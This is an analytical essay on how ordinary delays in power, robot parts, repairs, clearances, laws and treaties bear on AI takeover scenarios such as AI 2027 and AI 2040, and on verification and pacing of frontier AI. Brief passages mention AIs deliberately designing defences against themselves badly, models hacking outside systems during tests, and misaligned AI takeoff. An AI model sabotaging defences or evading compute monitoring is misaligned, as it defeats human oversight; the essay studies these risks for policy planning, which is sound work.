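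The IEA expects this growth even though shortages are holding it back. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging (the step that joins a processor to its memory), memory and power equipment. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned projects far exceed what the grids can now support, and developers won't build all of them. Some of the plans are probably duplicates, because a developer can apply in several places and build in one, so the queue for grid connections overstates the shortage of grid capacity.

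Two American projects show how much the delays vary. Elon Musk's company xAI says that in 2024 it got a data centre with 100,000 AI chips running in Memphis in 122 days. It moved into an empty appliance factory and brought in gas turbines on trailers instead of waiting for a full grid connection. The county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first ones arrived. In Santa Clara, California, the developer Digital Realty applied to build a data centre in 2019. Six years later, Bloomberg reported that the building stood empty for lack of sufficient power and that the city's utility expected to finish upgrading its grid in 2028.

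These are extreme cases, and xAI's way of getting around the grid becomes harder as more companies copy it, because they all need generators. But they show that a company with enough money and a high tolerance for legal trouble may be able to avoid delays in the usual process. A safety institute is less likely to run turbines before applying for a permit.

Local power delays may mostly change who is ahead in an AI race, while shortages of chip parts are more likely to give everyone extra time. A late grid connection delays one site, and the chips meant for it can go to a rival or to another state. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company could end up with chips in stock that it couldn't plug in. A shortage of memory or chip packaging slows the whole industry, though the companies with the largest advance orders suffer least.

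### Twelve million robots a year

In *AI 2027*, robot production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028, or 12 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If all the robots in the scenario were humanoid, output would have to grow 750-fold by the end of 2028, doubling about every four and a half months. Humanoid output has recently doubled every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

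Epoch AI expects that growth to slow, with output reaching about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 if nothing unusual happens. From there, the zones would need a 60-fold increase in one year, which means doubling about every two months. The target is far easier to reach if any robot counts. Factories already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, but most are vacuum cleaners, which would be of little use for building cars.

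Factory buildings look like the easier part. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Epoch AI thinks a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries, although an existing American car plant could be refitted in six to ten months. If factories reach about 60% of the output per square foot that one American robot maker plans for, as Epoch AI assumes, making 12 million humanoids a year would require about 130 million square feet, or 24 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them might take around 50,000 workers, which is a large project but one that many governments could manage.

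The parts are harder to get. The gears that the car plants don't make are precision reducers, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Epoch AI's basic humanoid has six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, hence the limit of 500,000 robots, even if no other industry gets any. That is about 30 times the output of 2025. Several other parts have low ceilings as well:

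| Part | Humanoids a year that current supply allows | Growth needed for 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 12 times |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | about 10 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 8 times |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | about 3 times |

A company that solved the reducer shortage would soon run short of torque sensors, so the bottleneck would move from one supplier to the next. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Epoch AI thinks a huge rise in demand could increase their output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Better software can also make up for simpler hardware, as when a robot does precise work with a plain gripper.

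Epoch AI assumes that demand for humanoid robots jumps at the end of 2027, when the first superintelligence appears in *AI 2027*. It estimates that three years later, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year and could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusually good luck. On these figures, the robots in *AI 2027* arrive at least two years too early.

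That estimate assumes ordinary human managers and leaves out robots that build robots. Both would make the estimate too slow for the story's world, but it's unclear by how much.

### Could robots multiply faster?

The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought estimates that the next could take about a year if robots build robots and cheap AI labour directs them.

Besides its calculation from American manufacturers' output, Forethought made one from a human manual worker's pay, about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as the average worker would do about six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today covers only a small share of the cost of its factory, which lasts for years. If the number of robots doubled every five months, new factories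 would be needed within weeks, at a much higher cost. Allowing for this lengthens the estimated doubling time to one or two years, and cheaper planning by AI shortens it to a year or less.

Forethought's calculation gives the incentive to build robots, which would indeed be enormous, but how fast they get built still depends on the suppliers. A robot can earn back its price without producing another robot. If a thousand companies have the money for new robots but the world has only enough gear reducers for half of them, the price of reducers goes up.

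Forethought expects the growth to accelerate. In many industries, costs fall as producers gain experience, and a robot that costs half as much to make can multiply twice as fast. Forethought guesses, based on other industries, that costs would halve after every one to five doublings. Its one figure for robots comes from an investment firm that didn't provide the raw data. Like *AI 2027*, it looks to animals for the limit on how fast robots could multiply. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

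These assumptions give a wide range of dates. Suppose output starts at Epoch AI's 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, the first doubling takes a year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of output. The first three doublings take three years and the next three take six months each, so output reaches 12 million a year in about mid-2032. It reaches that level in late 2029 if the growth rate doubles after every doubling of output, and in 2033 if it doubles after every five.

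Most of these dates are no earlier than Epoch AI's, even though Epoch AI assumes humans are in charge. Human factories can make the first few million robots much faster than a few robots can. Self-reproduction matters more later, and could then matter a great deal. In the middle case, output would be doubling about every three weeks by autumn 2033 unless something else ran out. A three-year delay at the start is useful, but it doesn't mean the later stages will be slow too.

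### Willow Run

Alexander defended the fast conversion in *AI 2027* by citing Willow Run, Ford's wartime bomber plant in Michigan. The plant's actual history fits the scenario less well than its reputation does.

| Date | Stage | Months after groundbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| January 1941 | Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, sketches the plan for the plant | – |
| April 1941 | Ford breaks ground | 0 |
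| September 1942 | The first bomber built there comes off the line | 17 |
| Spring 1944 | The plant makes over 400 bombers a month, about one an hour | about 36 |

Ford built Willow Run on farmland rather than converting a car factory, so the first 17 months are little guide to how long it takes to refit an existing plant. The later months are more relevant. Ford needed about another year and a half to get from the first bomber to full output, and by early 1943 the plant was far behind schedule.

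Mundane friction caused most of that delay. The plant was a long drive from Detroit, petrol and tyres were rationed, and there was little housing nearby. In some months more workers left than joined. The Army kept asking for changes to the bomber, but Ford had invested in hard steel dies that were expensive to alter. Ford eventually built the planes in batches, each with a fixed design, and left many of the changes to separate modification centres.

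Superintelligence could have avoided some of this delay by designing better dies, training new workers faster and perhaps persuading the Army to drop half its changes. But according to Sorensen's memoir, he sketched the plan in a single night, so the part that depended most on one clever person took the least time. Doing the rest in a year would have meant finding houses, machines and 40,000 workers three times as fast.

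Other wartime cases are similar. According to Epoch AI, annual growth in American production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold for fighters and from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold for tanks. Synthetic rubber grew fastest, at 4.65-fold a year, and even that industry took four years to build from almost nothing. A 60-fold increase would take two years and eight months at the rubber rate and four years at the fighter rate. Wartime governments also had the power to take materials away from other customers, which money can't always buy.

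Drone makers in Ukraine started in small workshops, and output passed 2 million a year, which is a reason not to rely too much on the need for big factories as a bottleneck. An AI that wanted armed machines could choose a design that doesn't need scarce gear reducers. The reducer shortage is therefore a better reason to expect a robot economy to arrive late than to expect protection from armed robots.

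### Repairs and spare parts

There is less evidence about maintenance than about any other friction covered here. Robot makers announce how many machines they build, but outsiders have little data on how often humanoids break down or how long repairs take. The closest good figures are for other kinds of machines.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training of a large model on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Meta still got more than 90% of the possible useful training time, because software restarted nearly all the jobs and people had to do substantial manual work only three times. With ten times as many chips and the same failure rate, interruptions would come roughly every 18 minutes, and the software would have to recover much faster. But this looks like a friction that good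 engineers, or good AI, can mostly control.

The F-35 fighter is a less encouraging case. The US Government Accountability Office reported in September 2023 that the American fleet could fly its missions only about 55% of the time, and that more than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair. The Pentagon had been buying aircraft for years while falling behind on setting up repair depots. A fighter is far more complicated than a warehouse robot, so the 55% figure can't be applied to robots. But because new machines are easier to announce than spare parts, robot buyers might also neglect repair capacity.

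Repairs also compete with new robots for the same scarce parts. Epoch AI's humanoid has about 22 reducers. If the zones have 12 million robots and each needs one new reducer a year, repairs would take 12 million reducers a year, while the world now makes about 17 million of the three main types. Unless the planners had ordered extra, they would have to choose between leaving robots idle and building fewer new ones.

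Groups of software agents need upkeep too. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) gives maintenance as an example of a drawback to weigh when adding agents. Somebody has to update an agent's instructions when the tools it uses change, though AI could probably do most of this work.

### Which delays could a smarter AI shorten?

Most real delays mix planning and paperwork, which more intelligence should shorten, with waits for an object to arrive or a test to finish:

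| Delay | What a smarter AI could shorten | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Failed AI experiments | Finding the fault | Running the experiment again |
| Work in large teams | Dividing tasks, writing shorter messages | Steps that depend on earlier steps |
| Power for a data centre | Choosing sites, designing, applying | Making transformers and building lines |
| Robot parts | Designing robots that need fewer precise gears | Building and testing machines that make gears |
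| New factories | Layout, purchasing, training staff | Construction, deliveries, trial runs |
| Repairs | Diagnosis, ordering parts in advance | Unexpected faults and transport |

The right-hand column can change, because AI can sometimes avoid a step it can't speed up. For example, xAI couldn't get grid power sooner, so it brought in generators, and a robot with wheels doesn't need knee joints. But a new design has to be tested, and a design that avoids one shortage often runs into another.

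AI could even lengthen the wait for testing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. If AI proposes a hundred new alloys for gears and a laboratory can test five a week, testing them all takes 20 weeks. A better AI would put the best alloys first, which would help a lot, but somebody would still have to run the chosen gears long enough to see whether they wear out.

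If a gear-cutting machine takes a year to build, a superintelligence that arrives in December 2027 won't get one until the end of 2028, unless someone ordered it earlier or another customer gives one up. Earlier AIs might have advised a company to order in time, but the company would have had to trust the forecast enough to pay for machines it didn't yet need. A government would likewise have to trust a forecast of a cyberattack enough to buy spare transformers in advance.

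## Delays in oversight, law and treaties

The people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe face ordinary delays too, so a scenario that leaves delays out can make the future look safer than it is. Suppose a regulator needs 18 months to hire and train inspectors, and a dangerous AI is 24 months away. Without delays, the regulator will be ready six months early. If ordinary delays make both timelines 50% longer, it will be ready nine months early. But if they slow only the regulator, it will be three months late.

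Whether a slow regulator also slows a company depends largely on what the company may do while it waits for a decision. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so a slow FDA delays the medicine. An AI company can usually train a new model and use it in-house without anyone's approval, so it can continue that work while regulation is delayed.

People's ability to check AI systems also seems to be growing more slowly than the systems' capabilities. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, called this gap "verification asymmetry". In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results with proofs that outsiders could check. Around the same time, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked other organisations' systems during tests, and nobody had a comparably reliable way to rule that out beforehand. Taylor, who set up the US Center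 for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, wants public, standardised testing tools.

### Do the defences stand still?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought that *AI 2027* made the defenders too slow. In *My response to AI 2027*, published on his own site in July 2025, he objected that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. In the scenario, medicine can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet in 2030 people have no good protection against the AI's biological weapons.

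Buterin guessed that better air in buildings could cut the spread of an airborne disease 4-fold, that testing people quickly so they know to isolate could cut it 3-fold, and that a modest boost to the immune system could cut it 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut it 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). Someone with measles infects about 15 other people if nobody is immune. After an 18-fold cut, each case would cause 0.83 more on average, and the outbreak would die out.

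This assumes that the defences are in place everywhere. Suppose landlords and schools have fitted air filters in only half of the places where people catch the disease. Better air then cuts the spread by 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4), or 1.6-fold, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. The total cut falls to 7.2-fold and each case leads to about two more, so the disease keeps spreading. A shortage of electricians to fit the filters could therefore make this defence fail even if the technology works.

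Buterin agreed that many of these measures would be unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. But he argued that in the world of *AI 2027*, if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps and filters. This objection is fair because the scenario removes delays for the attacker but keeps them for the defenders.

But somebody has to control that second AI and want to use it for defence. Buterin set three conditions: the leading AI must not control the local authorities that run physical security, it must be unable to hack all the defences at once, and it must not control what people hear so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. In *AI 2027*, the best American and Chinese AIs are on the same side by then. Some readers pointed out that these AIs would be designing the defences against themselves and could deliberately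 design them badly.

Buterin's argument is stronger if several independent AIs stay close to the frontier, and if superintelligence comes later than 2027, as he expects. He also pointed out that defences don't have to be complete, because an AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose and might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

### Clearances and laws

In *AI 2027*, most of OpenBrain's staff get security clearances within two months. In 2025 a top secret clearance took about eight months on average, according to figures from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does most of the vetting. Two months isn't absurd, though, because in 2004 Congress set a target of 60 days on average for the fastest 90% of applications, and the Pentagon met it around 2010, although its figures included lower-level clearances.

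Slow security clearances could hurt the overseers more than the company. Suppose the government in the scenario hires an outside safety expert in May 2027 to examine OpenBrain's models. If vetting takes eight months, the expert could start in January 2028. By then, the committee has voted to keep using Agent-4, and Agent-5 is advising the government. Agencies can grant interim access much sooner, but someone has to request it in time.

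Laws usually take longer than clearances. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024, with most rules taking effect later. Companies were supposed to start following the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, in August 2026. In November 2025, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, the Commission proposed postponing most of these rules to as late as December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on those dates in May 2026. On that schedule, the main high-risk rules will start more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed the Act.

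However, this postponement is weak evidence about oversight of the most advanced AI. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them a year later.

California moved faster with SB 53, a law that requires frontier AI companies to be more transparent. A state senator introduced the bill in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. But California was still deciding how to implement the law a year after it passed, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

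### Stopping is quicker than inspecting

Governments can also act within days. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July, 19 days later. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In March 2020 Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief law 16 days after the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic.

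Frightened governments seem able to forbid things and spend money quickly, especially when they already have the legal power. Building an organisation that can inspect something complicated takes much longer. For example, an official can send a letter ordering a company to switch off a model, but deciding whether the company can safely switch it back on requires people who know how to test it.

Nuclear arms control shows a similar difference:

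| Treaty | Talks open | From talks to signature | From signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | 4 years 9 months | 2 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | November 1969 | 2 years 6 months | 4 months |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | November 1981 | 6 years | 6 months |
| START I | June 1982 | 9 years 1 month | 3 years 4 months |
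| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | 2 years 8 months | Never |
| New START | May 2009 | 11 months | 10 months |

The first treaty took almost five years because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests. In July 1963 they left underground tests out of the treaty and banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. They finished the text in ten days of talks, and the treaty was in force 12 weeks after those talks began.

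New START was the fastest of the treaties with on-site inspections, but its negotiators could build on 15 years of inspections under START I. The breakup of the Soviet Union delayed START I after signature because three more countries then had to join.

The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty can't enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. The United States and China both signed in 1996, but neither has ratified it. The treaty has still had effects. Its organisation built a worldwide network of about 300 monitoring stations, and for more than two decades after 1998 only North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. An AI agreement could also help before it was legally in force, if governments chose to follow it.

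### What AI 2040 has to build

*AI 2040: Plan A* relies on a new inspection system that would have to be ready very soon after the United States and China make a deal. In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and the AI Futures Project says they succeed "only in the nick of time". Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that the countries resume training more capable AIs in January 2030.

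*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan whose main steps are for the two governments to take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them into data centres that the other side can audit. Devices there show what the chips are doing. The project estimates that a country could hide about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme using them would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage.

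| What the plan needs | Size of the job | What could hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Joint control of new chips | A few designers and factories | Taiwan and other chip-making countries want their own terms |
| Locations of existing chips | 98.5% of them | Missing or false customer records |
| Audited data centres | Inspectors from each side in the other's country | Hiring, training, visas, clearances |
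| Monitoring devices | One to two years of development; billions of dollars at first | One side doesn't trust the other's hardware |
| Close coordination | Hundreds of officials in each government | Vacancies, translation, secrecy rules |

The cost and the number of officials come from an interview with Kokotajlo by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He said the devices would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, which suggests that money isn't the main obstacle. He compared the work to that of American and Soviet staff in the Second World War, who talked constantly about who would do what without trusting each other.

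Time looks like a bigger problem. If the devices take one to two years and have to be ready by January 2030, work must start between January 2028 and January 2029, before the deal exists. Somebody therefore has to pay for devices that neither government has promised to use.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly finds that checking data centres appears possible within a few years if serious efforts begin. That would require special-purpose hardware in the data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides trust to run checks without exposing secrets. But Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring hasn't started or isn't on track. The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium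 with industry to build such tools.

The diplomacy could easily be late too. If talks began in January 2029 and the treaty took as long as New START, it would enter into force in autumn 2030. A less formal agreement could avoid a Senate vote and save several months, but the next president could drop it more easily.

Larsen wrote that the plan doesn't depend on the January 2030 date, because the countries could stay paused until they were confident in their safeguards. David (in Somerville), who is not an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the verification tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to check compliance. Once ready, the tools would allow the data centres to turn back on.

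That would be the AI equivalent of the 1963 treaty, a crude ban that is comparatively easy to check. It would also cut off many paying customers, so governments would be less willing to agree to it. If the tools for checking compliance arrived late, a deal would therefore be harder to reach, but still possible.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, suggests postponing another hard part of Plan A, the limits on how many robots each country may have. The reviewer expects these limits to be the hardest part to negotiate, since there is no obvious way to balance American and Chinese interests and people will argue about what counts as a robot. Leaving the limits out of the main deal for a year or two would keep that argument from delaying everything else.

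The AI Futures Project doesn't expect any of this to go smoothly. Rodriguez and Cox report that the project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Friedman gives the project's range as 3–15%, and cites its estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the chance of a deal is 10%, the chance of one that is still largely intact ten years later is about 5%.

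### Politics at home

Alexander explained that in *AI 2040* America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves realistically. This lets the authors test whether China might cooperate, but it leaves out most friction within America by design.

Friedman objected that an alarmed president couldn't simply reorganise the AI industry, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear the companies' objections, and states influence energy and construction. Friedman also argued that governments are good at particular tasks, and that fear doesn't make them good at new ones. Plan A needs China and the United States each to have both control over industry and institutions suited to open audits. China can direct companies and build quickly but is poorly suited to open audits, while the United States has stronger legal institutions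 but less control over industry.

The June export-control action shows that the US government can direct an AI company very quickly when it wants to. But stopping two models for 19 days is far easier than running audits for ten years, so Friedman's objection mostly holds.

The AI Futures Project's paid consultant also thought the plan underrated domestic politics. The consultant expected AI to cause serious political trouble in both the United States and China long before superintelligence, with Republicans worrying about censorship, Democrats about powerful technology entrepreneurs, and Chinese leaders about control over their own population. Those fears could make both governments cautious without a treaty. The consultant thought a treaty would be more durable if it built on existing domestic regulation, and that leaders could use a deal imposed from the top to gain power at home.

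The consultant cited the mathematician John von Neumann, who is said to have favoured a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. In the abstract, two rivals with nuclear weapons seemed bound to fight, so it was better to strike first. Many concrete frictions kept the two powers from the war that this reasoning predicted. The consultant worries that people who treat a race with China as inevitable could help bring it about.

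That is a good reason to distrust a simple model of a race, but the Cold War is only one case, and it included some very close calls. Similar friction also slowed its arms treaties. If domestic quarrels keep both governments from racing, they may also keep them from inspecting each other's data centres. And most of the racing in AI so far is between companies, which can keep competing while politicians argue.

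The AI Futures Project took up part of this criticism. The day after publishing *AI 2040*, Larsen said the plan's authors were especially uncertain about American governance, and asked for scenarios in which domestic regulation comes first. By the end of July, Kokotajlo had told Rodriguez and Cox that he now thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. This approach avoids waiting for diplomats. In September, however, concern about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for an upcoming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

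Some friction in *AI 2040* would be worth keeping, because a slower handover of control would give people time to object. The consultant pointed out that AI alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and humanity hands over control in 2040. Most people couldn't understand and consent to such a change in two years.

### Waiting on purpose

A law can require a company to wait for inspectors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. The proposed law would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

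In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 arrives in September 2027 and helps to build Agent-5 by December. A 60- to 90-day wait would have delayed the start of that work until November or December, so the oversight committee could have met first.

A fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. If a company needs six months to build each new model, a 75-day wait makes the cycle about 40% longer. If it needs only one month, the same wait makes the cycle three and a half times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could keep helping with research during the wait. A company might also avoid the rule by making several small improvements, none of which counts as "much stronger".

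Sixty to 90 days could be enough for inspectors who already have their clearances, tests and computing power, but it's only about a third of the time a new inspector needed to get a top secret clearance in 2025. It's probably far too short to fix a seriously misaligned AI. When asked why a fix couldn't take a month or two, Kokotajlo answered that "most things take more than three months".

Somebody also has to check that the company is waiting. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this requires regular, independently audited reports of how companies use their computing power. Otherwise a company could run the new model on chips that nobody is monitoring. Dean and Larsen (2026) think in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that ordinary company logs wouldn't be reliable enough if companies had a strong reason to cheat, but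 that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%.

The same reports could also support a delay that slows the whole period, including work by older models, instead of adding a fixed wait. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts the share of its computing power that goes to making AI more capable from 66% to 20%. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing power would make an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) six times slower. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, the cut in the example would make it about two and a half times slower.

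Either policy would take time to set up. A federal bill introduced in January 2027 that moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect in January 2028. In the July interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, which would give the law almost a year to work. But by November the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, before the law took effect. Companies could agree to wait before any law required them to, but they could not prove to one another that they were waiting until they had auditors.

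## Ways to test a scenario before acting on it

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) proposes testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and noting where the story stops being plausible.

A writer can test a scenario by repeatedly asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. Asking what happens next exposes gaps. For example, a plan to beat China to AGI needs to explain what America would do with its lead in the year before China catches up. The world is in equilibrium when everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. If a government in the story has signed a treaty it dislikes and isn't looking for a way out, the writer has to explain why.

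A reader of *AI 2040* raised a question of this kind on the AI Futures Project's blog, asking why American politicians who become so alarmed by the power of AI companies don't simply take them over. Another reader thought the equilibrium test was no use with leaders like Trump, who act on ego or whim. The project had partly allowed for this, since it accepts that people don't always act in their own interest and asks only that the story explain why when they don't.

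The project's best example comes from its own drafting. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that a robust agreement would be far harder without verification technology, much of which didn't exist yet. So they went back and added an earlier crash programme to build it, and they also changed their current policy priorities.

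The two questions are useful for finding missing steps like that one. They are less useful for finding steps that would take longer than the story allows, because a story can pass both even if its inspectors arrive the next morning. To catch mundane friction, the writer should also ask who has to do each thing and how long it took last time.

The project acknowledges four drawbacks of scenarios. Readers get stuck on specifics, because a story doesn't show which details are uncertain or which matter. A scenario takes longer to read and write than a list of principles, and *AI 2040* took up most of the team's time for a year. Writers may grow more confident while still confused about the parts they glossed over. They may also anchor on one future. The experiments on imagined outcomes suggest that the last two drawbacks are serious.

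The verification example is also the only evidence that the method works, and it comes from the method's inventors. But the project treats scrutiny as a minimum requirement, like asking a construction firm for a blueprint before considering its bid, and even a one-page scenario is better than nothing for that purpose.

### Assume that it failed

A premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, takes less than an hour. The leader asks the team to imagine that their project has failed badly, and each person spends a few minutes writing down why. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have shared them all, then look for ways to strengthen the plan. The exercise gives people permission to mention doubts they would keep quiet about in an ordinary meeting.

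A 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave longer explanations for events they treated as certain, but it didn't test whether the explanations were right. Klein overstated this result when he cited the study for his claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. In a later experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 178 people assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other kinds of criticism did. That's useful against overconfidence, but it doesn't show that they ended up with a better plan.

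An AI scenario needs two premortems, both set in 2031. The team explains why the robot factories never reached full output in the first, and why inspectors never got into the data centres in the second. A team that does only the first will find many reasons to worry less, because it will miss the frictions that could hold up safeguards.

### Borrow the durations from past projects

A premortem produces reasons a scenario might fail, but it doesn't estimate dates. Reference class forecasting, the standard remedy for the planning fallacy, does. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned it into a three-step procedure: find a set of similar finished projects, see how their results were distributed, and place the new project within that distribution.

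In 2004 British planners used reference class forecasting for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The basic cost estimate was £255 million. Half of past rail projects had overrun by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. The planners therefore needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and about £400 million for an 80% chance.

Reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from those of similar past projects, has better evidence behind it than the other methods. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared it with standard forecasting methods on data from real projects, and it gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and time. But the forecast depends on which projects count as similar, and there has not yet been a robot economy to use as a comparison.

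Past cases don't always lead to a more sceptical forecast. Epoch AI found that wars and other sudden shocks to demand had made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. Applying this to humanoid robots gave an estimate of 10 to 30 million made a year by the end of 2030. Epoch AI got a lower estimate by looking at factories and gears, which made 5 to 10 million a year plausible. It makes sense to produce both kinds of estimate and investigate any large gap between them.

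### Plans that can survive a wrong date

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army in the late 1980s. It is meant for situations where nobody can trust the forecast. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and pick out those that could fail within the plan's lifetime. For each of these, they choose signposts (early signs that it is failing), shaping actions to keep it true, and hedging actions in case it fails anyway.

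Suppose a government assumes that AI will need human workers until at least 2032. A surge in orders for gear-cutting machines would be a signpost. Limits on robot production would be a shaping action, and training people to run power stations without AI would be a hedge. Planners have used this method for decades, but there are no good controlled tests of it.

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out in 2003, uses a computer to do something similar on a larger scale. Analysts run a plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for what the failures have in common, then change the plan and run it again. RAND tried 200 combinations for a water agency in southern California. Most of the costly failures combined much less rain, a bigger loss of imported water than expected, and less water soaking into the ground. The agency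 could watch for those conditions without having to predict the climate.

A toy example with invented costs shows how a decision can stay the same even when evidence about friction makes a scenario less likely. Training inspectors now costs 1 unit whether dangerous AI comes early or late. Waiting costs nothing if it comes late and 10 units if it comes early. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 10 times the probability of early arrival, so training now is cheaper whenever that probability is above 10%. If evidence about friction cuts the probability from 40% to 20%, training now is still cheaper.

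Using several scenarios has some experimental support. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to choose a strategy for managing a fishery. Those who saw several scenarios chose strategies that worked across the whole range of futures more often than those who saw a forecast, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. But the researchers had a model of the fishery, and nobody has a model of an AI takeover good enough to justify running it 10,000 times.

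Planners without a model can use a small set of contrasting scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers British officials five, from a slowdown in progress to a takeoff with misaligned AI. It scores each one from one to five on six uncertainties: capability, access, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. The original set was developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The team combined the extremes of five uncertainties in 32 ways and cut these combinations to 13, and the experts voted for the final five.

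The scenarios leave out anything the British government might do, so that officials can add their own policy and see how it fares in each future. The scenarios have no probabilities and they overlap, so the usual fix for a total like Tetlock's 158%, rescaling the estimates to add up to 100%, doesn't work here.

The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its five scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely adopted, although legal, organisational and other barriers could keep adoption low. So none of them combines superhuman AI with ministries that have yet to adopt it. A department that wants to test its own speed should add a scenario that does.

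*AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), identifies twenty policy options for Europe that should be robust across CFG's own five scenarios, which range from a plateau to a takeoff.

### Let the umpire impose the delays

An exercise can test what happens between a decision and its result, as long as the umpire makes the players wait. Shenk and colleagues describe six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Players first learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

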